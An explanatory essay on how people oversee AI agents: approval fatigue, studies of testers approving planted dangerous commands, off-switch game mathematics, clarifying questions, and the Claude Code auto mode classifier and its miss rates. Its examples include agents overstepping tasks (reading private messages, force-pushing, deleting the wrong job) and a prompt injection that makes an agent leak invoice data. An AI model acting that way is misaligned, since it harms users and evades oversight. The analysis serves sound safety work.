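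Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and 50 of the proposed actions are bad. An attentive user rejects 40 of the bad ones, so 10 of the 960 approvals are mistakes, or about 1 percent. A tired user rejects only 5, so 45 of the 995 approvals are mistakes, or 4.5 percent. The developer sees the rejection rate fall from 4 percent to 0.5 percent, which makes the agent look better even though it has not changed.

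TAMER's rule of learning nothing from silence does not help here, because a careless approval is a click just like a careful one. Delay makes the loop harder to break, because if a bad action causes harm that appears only weeks later, the developer may already have trained a new version on the approval.

Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but have not measured it. Each part is plausible, since developers train models on human feedback and people prefer agreeable answers. The effect's strength depends on how much weight developers give to approvals from ordinary use, so a developer who relies mainly on paid judges or automatic checks would see less of it. Mitchell and colleagues also say that relying on feedback from other models weakens human feedback as a means of correction.

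They accept training on preferences only if developers audit the approvals against an independent measure of how well people oversee the agent. One measure they propose is planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the user catches. The tired user in the example would catch about one in ten, and a developer who knew that could leave this user's approvals out of the training data. They also suggest checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue, which would be early evidence that the loop exists.

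## Approval before action and how users respond to it

A careless approval does harm long before a developer trains on it, because the agent acts on it at once. An approval gate is a point at which the agent proposes an action and waits for the user to agree before taking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built around such gates. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it asks by default before running commands or modifying files.

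When an action requires approval, the agent waits for the user's answer before taking it, so a slow response causes delay instead of leaving the action unchecked. If the photo archive agent had asked before moving the first file, every file would have stayed in place during the 5.5 minutes the user took to respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users who must approve every command and file change can't start a large task and walk away. At 16 seconds per request, 100 requests take about 27 minutes, and if a request arrives just after the user leaves for lunch, the agent has to wait until they return.

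The protection depends on the user reading the request and being able to judge it. In the earlier example with 20 harmful departures, a user who refuses all 20 suffers no harm from them, while one who refuses only three waits just as often and approves the other 17.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people read these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

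Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic also gave the commands to its automated reviewer, a classifier, which blocked 937, or 89 percent.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

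The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it explains only a small part of why testers approved the dangerous command. Even early on, about 83 percent approved it. If the early refusal rate had held throughout, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143. Anthropic does not say in its post whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so the decline may also partly reflect differences between testers who got through many prompts and those who got through few.

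The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing of their own if a folder had been destroyed, and someone paid to finish a coding task has little reason to delay it. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the post that announced the classifier as the new default. With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people would behave the same way with their own files.

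An independent study found much more resistance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may welcome a phone call they didn't request.

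The conditions made it easy for users to stay attentive. The requests were in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the requests were overreach, so users had good reason to keep looking for it.

Yan's results also count against asking users less often as a remedy. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten to the participants. They approved 46.1 percent of the overreach, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that saw every action. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Its members saw about 11 requests each and approved 66.8 percent of the overreach that reached them, but this group is harder to compare with the others because the rules people chose determined which requests they saw. The session was also too short to produce the fatigue that sets in after dozens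 of prompts, so cutting hundreds of requests to a few might still help. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that blocked the least.

### Small requests and large ones

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent, also from Anthropic. Neither figure proves that users are careless. If 3 percent of requests should be refused, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 percent, but so might a careless user who refuses the wrong ones. The experiment with the testers is more informative because the right answer was known in advance.

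The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A plan describes how the agent intends to do a task. People may read large requests and click through small ones, and there are good reasons to expect this. A plan typically comes when the user still has the task in mind, and it describes the work in ordinary language. A command interrupts whatever the user has moved on to, and may come after dozens of others that afternoon.

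But rejecting a plan is different from refusing a command, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The agent then proposes a new one. The 39 percent figure therefore shows that users engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because it planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts.

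Reading a small request closely may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal. Only someone who knows what the agent put in the file several steps earlier can see the problem.

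Approving the plan would not have prevented this, because the agent later departed from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A plan review requires one decision from the user instead of forty, but every later step goes unchecked unless something else checks it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore lists plan preview and step confirmation as separate mechanisms, with confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.

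Many users respond to the burden of approving actions by letting the agent act without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of these rules are very broad. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

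*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so a few involved both. A strict approval requirement can therefore protect less than a lenient one if it annoys the user enough to turn it off.

### From approving to interrupting

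People who switch off approval may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, including sessions in Claude Code, to see how oversight changes with experience. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

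At the pace given earlier of one step every 20 to 60 seconds, a median turn contains about one or two steps and a 45-minute turn contains 45 to 135. Turn length limits how much an agent can do before a user who looks only when it stops sees the work, but it differs from feedback latency because the user may be watching throughout.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

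The two trends are compatible. A new user who approves each action can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The most experienced were also unusually heavy users. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day.

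Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Other users already had enough help, or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent goes wrong.

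Interrupting also brings back the risk that approval before action had removed, because the user can only respond to something the agent has already begun. This is often a good tradeoff for a code change that the user can reverse, since it saves a lot of waiting, but a bad one for an irreversible action such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the tool calls made through its public API are irreversible.

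Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents that are more useful when they don't stop for approval. Its testers' poor results support the conclusion, but Yan's participants blocked more than half the overreach when they approved each action. Requiring approval for every action would probably give some protection in short, unfamiliar tasks and much less in a long day of routine commands.

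### Why reliable agents are hard to watch

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. Their 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, argues that an agent that nearly always works can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Part of the reason is that when bad requests are rarer, the user has to read more to find each one. Suppose a user takes 16 seconds to read a request and catches every bad one. If one request in 50 is bad, the user catches one for about every 13 minutes of reading. If only one in 1,000 is bad, each catch takes about four and a half hours.

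Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines under these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to two older findings about automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. Both affect an approval gate because the user sees the agent's proposal before forming their own view.

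In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately relaxed their checks on work that did not matter much, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes contained a defect that made a check fail visibly. Participants readily found the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they either ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect or misread evidence that could have revealed it. Working closely with the agent therefore did not guarantee effective oversight. A confident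 user also has no reason to check again, so the mistake may stay hidden until it causes damage.

Practice at the underlying task helps people notice such faults, and agents take that practice away. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. In an example from Passi and Singh, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the group, and by luck the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers caught the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer, and they recognised it because they knew the average should include every fly.

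There is still little evidence that people who oversee agents lose skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite early measurements of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, along with accounts from users who feel their abilities are declining. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". These measurements and self-reports cannot show that supervising an agent for a year makes someone worse at catching its mistakes.

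Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is still running. This is a reason why adapting is harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may be an early example of such adaptation.

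### Making requests easier to judge

Users may approve requests they should reject because the requests give them too little information. Passi and Singh list four things that effective oversight needs: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, the ability to observe its actions well enough, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention when it fails. They found that developers mostly provide ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The user may then be blamed for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

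Showing the user everything gives them too much to read. In one case Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a single question about where American presidents were born. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few signs that reveal a failure in time to act. For instance, a researcher in the laboratory checked an analysis of a walking fly by plotting its left and right legs, since lines that did not alternate would mean something had already gone wrong.

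Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt. Each version either added information to the previous one or organised the same information better. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
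|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version showed the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, without indicating whether this broke the user's rule. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the organised version.

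Deliberate friction makes it harder to approve an action without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking them at important moments what evidence would change their mind. They also recommend enforced breaks and letting users review related actions together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to a person, who can change the details of an action or add context before it goes ahead, rather than only approve it.

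Users may not welcome approval gates. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their overreliance, and someone who dislikes a gate can often turn it off. More encouragingly, Dissanayake and colleagues' findings suggest that users start paying attention again when they can see a reason to. But users soon stop treating a warning as a reason if it appears on every request. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, though 12 decisions per person were too few to measure it.

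The study's results also look less favourable at a realistic rate of unsafe requests. If ten of an agent's 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the organised version would reduce unsafe approvals from about 5.5 to 2.4. Users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. For ten irreversible payments or deletions, the extra reading would take less than three minutes.

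## When the agent should stop and ask

Every approval request takes the user's time, even if it prevents no mistakes. An agent that asks about every action wastes most of that time, but one that never asks leaves the user to discover its mistakes afterwards. The agent should ask when the answer is likely to be worth more than the wait for it, so it needs a way to estimate the answer's value.

### The value of an answer

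Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this choice as a game between a person and a robot, here the user and the agent. The agent is considering one action, which is worth U to the user. U is positive if the user would be glad of the action and negative if they would regret it. The user knows U, while the agent has only an estimate that gives a probability to each possible value. The agent's goal is to get the user as much value as it can, and it has three options:

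- act without asking, which gives the user U;
- stop, which gives the user 0;
- propose the action and let the user decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent would let a person switch it off, so the first option they give the agent includes disabling the off switch. The same mathematics applies to an ordinary approval request.

A user who judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and refuses it if U is negative, so asking always yields the larger of U and 0. Without asking, the agent has to act or stop on its estimate alone. The value of asking is the difference:

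E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over all the values the agent considers possible. This difference is never negative. It is zero if the agent is certain whether the action is good or bad, and positive if it thinks either is possible.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to cancel a subscription that the user seems to have stopped using. It measures U in hundreds of dollars, and its estimate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1, so it expects cancelling to be worth $100. If the standard deviation is 2, cancelling has a 31 percent chance of harming the user, with an average loss of $128 when it does. The user's answer is worth the product of the two, about $40 (0.40 in units of U). If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance of harm falls to 2.3 percent and the average loss to $19, so the answer is worth about 42 cents (0.004).

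### The price of waiting

Asking is free in this game. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that its main results depend on this assumption. As an illustration, one can add a waiting cost c, which covers both the user's time and the harm done by postponing the action. Asking is then worthwhile only if

E[max(U, 0)] − c > max(E[U], 0)

If each minute of waiting costs $1, the agent with the standard deviation of 2 should ask a user who replies within 40 minutes, while the agent with the standard deviation of 0.5 should ask only a user who replies within 25 seconds. If the user takes an hour, neither should ask, even though the first has a 31 percent chance of doing harm. Slow feedback therefore reduces oversight even when the agent's only aim is to serve the user.

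A small chance of a very large loss can make asking worth the wait. Suppose the more confident agent learns of a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling will also erase records worth $50,000. This adds about $50 to the value of asking, enough to justify a 50-minute wait. Irreversible actions are therefore the first candidates for an approval gate. Waiting also costs less if the agent can do other work in the meantime, and postponing the cancellation by an hour may cost the user nothing.

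### Users who answer wrongly

The value of an answer falls quickly if the user makes mistakes. If the user answers wrongly 10 percent of the time, whatever the stakes, the $40 answer is worth only $22. At 22 percent it is worth nothing, and the agent does better relying on its own estimate. For the more confident agent, an error rate of 0.4 percent is enough to make asking pointless.

The approval study by Hossain and colleagues gives more realistic error rates. If the user judged the subscription as accurately as people in that study judged requests with only a short description, the answer would be worth about $6, or about $10 if the request were organised around the consequence. A better request can therefore justify a longer wait, although these figures assume that people make mistakes about large losses as often as about small ones.

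Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a user who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a normal estimate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of asking is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the user allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as U increases, and P(override) is the chance that the user decides against the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and the user's answers follow the true value closely. The second is the loss the agent would expect if the overrides were random. The paper's example of a user with too little judgment is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

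Adults also struggle to judge an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm several tasks to do with a web-browsing agent. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with this display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In terms of the inequality, the display reduced c without making the answers much better.

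In the same study, people's idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked, which casts doubt on the assumption that the user knows U. A user who is still working out what they want may sincerely give an early answer that turns out to be wrong.

### When the agent knows something the user does not

Even a user who reasons perfectly can give a poor answer if the agent has information they lack. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an agent has code that will delete some files. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The agent knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version the computer runs.

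| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the user does best to agree on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs old code without asking, which at worst causes a small loss, and asks only about new code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

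If the agent tells the user which code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4, or 2, so always asking is the best policy. Partial improvements don't reliably lead the agent to ask more. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can in some cases make it optimal for the agent to defer less often.

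### Agents that are sure and wrong

The agent computes the value of asking from its own estimate, so an overconfident agent will not ask when it should. Suppose waiting costs $5, and the agent believes the standard deviation is 0.5 when the evidence supports 2. It expects an answer to be worth 42 cents, so it cancels the subscription without asking, which costs the user about $35 more on average than asking would. An underconfident agent asks when it doesn't need to and wastes about $4.60.

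Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the user, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the user is not fully rational, only an uncertain agent has any reason to leave its off switch working.

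Carey objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and that people should be able to redirect it even if it does. They can't count on redirecting an agent that defers only because its probabilities are right. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Carey's work, describes a weaker requirement, under which shutdown depends on one small verified module rather than on all of the agent's beliefs. A simple version for everyday agents would be a program that requires approval before the agent deletes more than 20 files at once, however sure the agent is.

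Developers can also test whether an agent's confidence is accurate. If it puts the chance of an objection at 2 percent, users should object to about 2 in 100 such actions. But an agent that asks only when it is unsure never collects this evidence, because nobody reviews the actions it was sure about. It also has to ask about a few of those, chosen at random. If users object to 30 in 100 of them, the agent needs to ask much more often.

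### When nobody replies

An agent also has to estimate how long a reply will take and decide what to do if none comes. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that helped members of a research group reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. An early version learned from examples when to ask its user, but after asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat waiting in a meeting room.

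The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Their solution was to plan a whole sequence in advance. For example, Friday could ask the user, move the meeting back by 15 minutes to gain time, and decide for itself only if there was still no reply. They calculated the value of a decision made at time t as

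EQ(t) − W(t)

where EQ(t) is the expected quality of the decision and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. Averaging this over the times at which the user might reply gives the value of asking, so it is a published and more general version of the waiting cost above. The assistants used this method around the clock for months and, by the researchers' account, consistently made sensible decisions. Much of the waiting cost fell on colleagues, but a single user can face the same pressure when an offer is about to expire.

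A time limit on waiting for the user's reply is not always useful. If the user is equally likely to reply in any minute, and each minute of delay does the same harm, an agent that was right to start waiting is right to continue. Giving up makes sense if a long silence makes it likely that the user has gone out, or if delay does more harm as a deadline approaches. Even then, the agent should not treat silence as approval, and it can often skip the action and leave a note.

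### Where to place a few reviews

On a long task, a user may prefer to set aside time for a few reviews instead of answering questions as they arise. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, worked out where to place a fixed number of them. In their model, an agent builds something in stages, such as the sections of a report. Its error at each stage grows with the number of stages since the last review. A review removes a fixed share of the error in the stages since the previous one, and takes longer late in the task because the user has more to read. The best schedule minimises

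remaining error + total cost of reading

Researchers have proved that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the task goes on. If each stage takes much more effort to read than the last, all the reviews should come at the start.

Suppose a task has ten stages and three reviews. The error is 1 in the first stage, rises by 1 with each stage, and returns to 1 in the stage after a review. Each review removes 80 percent of the error made since the previous one and takes 0.4 units of reading effort for each stage completed so far. Reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9 leave an error of 4.6 and take 7.2 units of reading effort, a total of 11.8. The schedule with the lowest total has reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. It leaves an error of 5.4 and takes 5.6 units of reading effort, a total of 11.

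The uneven schedule therefore produces slightly worse work but saves reading time. If reading took no time, nearly equal gaps would leave the least error. They would also leave the least error if the last review came at a fixed stage and the user read only what was new since the previous review, because every schedule would then require the same total reading. Software that highlights changes could remove most of the reason for uneven gaps.

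Luo and Ding tested five review schedules and a no-review baseline on two tasks. An agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts, and built ten web pages. Language models played both the human reviewer, who knew what the result should look like, and the judge, who scored quality from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Papers: tokens read | Papers: quality | Web pages: reading cost | Web pages: quality |
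|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

Having any reviews at all made the clearest difference. For the papers, the last three schedules differed in quality by far less than the margin of error, so early reviews mainly reduced the amount of reading. For the web pages, late reviews did clearly worse than reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6. But the schedule of 1, 4 and 9, which also has widening gaps, scored below the nearly even one. The experiment calculated the amount of reading for web pages by adding up the stage numbers, so it did not measure how long a person would need.

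The model also assumes that the agent can revise earlier stages. This assumption fits a draft better than a series of emails, since a user who reviews the work at stage 9 cannot take back an email the agent sent at stage 5.

### Scheduled reviews, plan reviews and questions

Reviews at fixed intervals do not depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong. If the user reviews the work every 30 minutes and a mistake is equally likely at any time, the next review comes an average of 15 minutes after the mistake. At one step every 20 to 60 seconds, the agent takes 15 to 45 more steps in that time. The user also spends time on reviews in which they find nothing wrong.

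Users can review the plan before any of those steps, and they do engage with plans, rejecting 39 percent of them in Claude Code. But many errors enter later. Wang and colleagues traced 37 of their 95 failed runs to errors made while setting up the task or deliberating about what to do, sometimes partway through the run. Even a perfect review of the initial plan would therefore have missed the other 58, including 34 in which the error entered while an agent was carrying out an action.

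The agent can ask questions at exactly the right moment, and it takes none of the user's time when it has no doubts. But it can ask only about the doubts it has. The three methods can work together. Magentic-UI, the system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, lets users edit the plan, take over the browser at any time and approve irreversible actions.

### What clarifying questions achieve

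Asking a question at the start can prevent an error that later reviews would otherwise have to catch. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, using 250 software problems from which they had removed important details. Before starting work, a coding agent could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the full description.

| What the agent had | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
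|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description only | 22.4% | 0 |
| Answers to questions from GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Answers to questions from GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to questions from CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI is a small model trained to ask about information that affects success and that a user can plausibly supply. It and GPT-5 differ by only three solved tasks out of 250, so its main advantage is that it asked fewer questions. If each question took a user one minute, GPT-5's questions would take about 39 minutes for every additional task solved, and CLARITI's about 21.

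Success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and users could answer a smaller share of them. In one case, a program's PDF output contained unwanted spaces. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5's questions included one about an internal typesetting detail that few users would know. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per task and solved 24.4 percent of tasks, barely more than the agent that asked nothing.

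Current models sometimes ask unnecessary questions and sometimes ask too few. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, used a language model to classify the questions agents asked. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent of its runs with questions, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent of theirs. Across all models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26 percent of runs with questions, and in 48 percent of those that failed. The higher share in failed runs may be partly because those tasks were harder.

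Agents may also fail to notice what is missing from their instructions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents' task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower with an unclear goal than with full instructions, partly because they paused to ask for what they needed. Unclear background information made them use more computation without succeeding more often. With unclear constraints, they broke the user's rules more often. An agent can finish a task without knowing about a constraint, so it may have no reason to stop and ask.

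*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives an example in which a tool call fails because information is missing, and the agent then asks a targeted question. This works for a flight booking without a date, because the booking cannot go through. But a deletion can succeed even when the agent is missing the user's condition, so no error prompts it to ask. After compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait, her agent still had a clear task and working commands, neither of which would have prompted a question.

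## Automated reviewers that answer in the user's place

Once Yue's agent had lost her condition, it had no reason to ask a question, because its task was clear and its commands worked. A second model can check each action before it runs, whether or not the agent asks a question. It compares the action with what the user seems to want, then allows or blocks it without waiting for the user. When its verdict matches the one the user would have given, the user has nothing to correct. But it must infer that verdict from a limited record of what the user has said.

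### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's version of this idea is auto mode. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user wants, misjudge what an action will affect, follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode for the first two because it had examples from its own testing. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete it.

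In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, an action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, and actions that the user has permitted with a narrow rule. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later in the project's record of changes.
2. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that first gives a quick yes-or-no answer without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
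3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. An action that passes this second check goes ahead.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore cannot win approval with a persuasive argument, and hostile text on a web page does not reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious content. Without the explanations and results, however, the classifier cannot always tell where a detail came from, such as a job name the user never mentioned.

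Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It was worse at catching overeager actions when it could also read the agent's text and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

### Why there are two stages

Anthropic tested the quick filter alone and both stages together on three sets of actions.

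| Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The quick filter blocks many harmless actions. The second stage reverses most of those mistakes, along with some correct blocks. If these rates applied to the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 20 harmful departures, the filter alone would miss about 1.3 of the 20 and block 848 harmless actions. Adding the second stage would raise the number missed to about 3.4 and reduce the number of harmless actions blocked to 40.

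A single needless block does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way. But each one counts towards the limit of 20. Needless blocks would use up that limit after about 235 actions on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The user would then be back to answering prompts.

The 17 percent figure is about nine missed actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out misbehaviour that nobody noticed. The company calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably worse for people who approve every action carefully.

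### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent decided to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

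Reading the request more closely will not always settle such cases. One user who says "clean up my branches" means only the copies on their own computer, while another also means the copies their colleagues use. A third has not thought about the difference and would decide only after seeing the list of branches.

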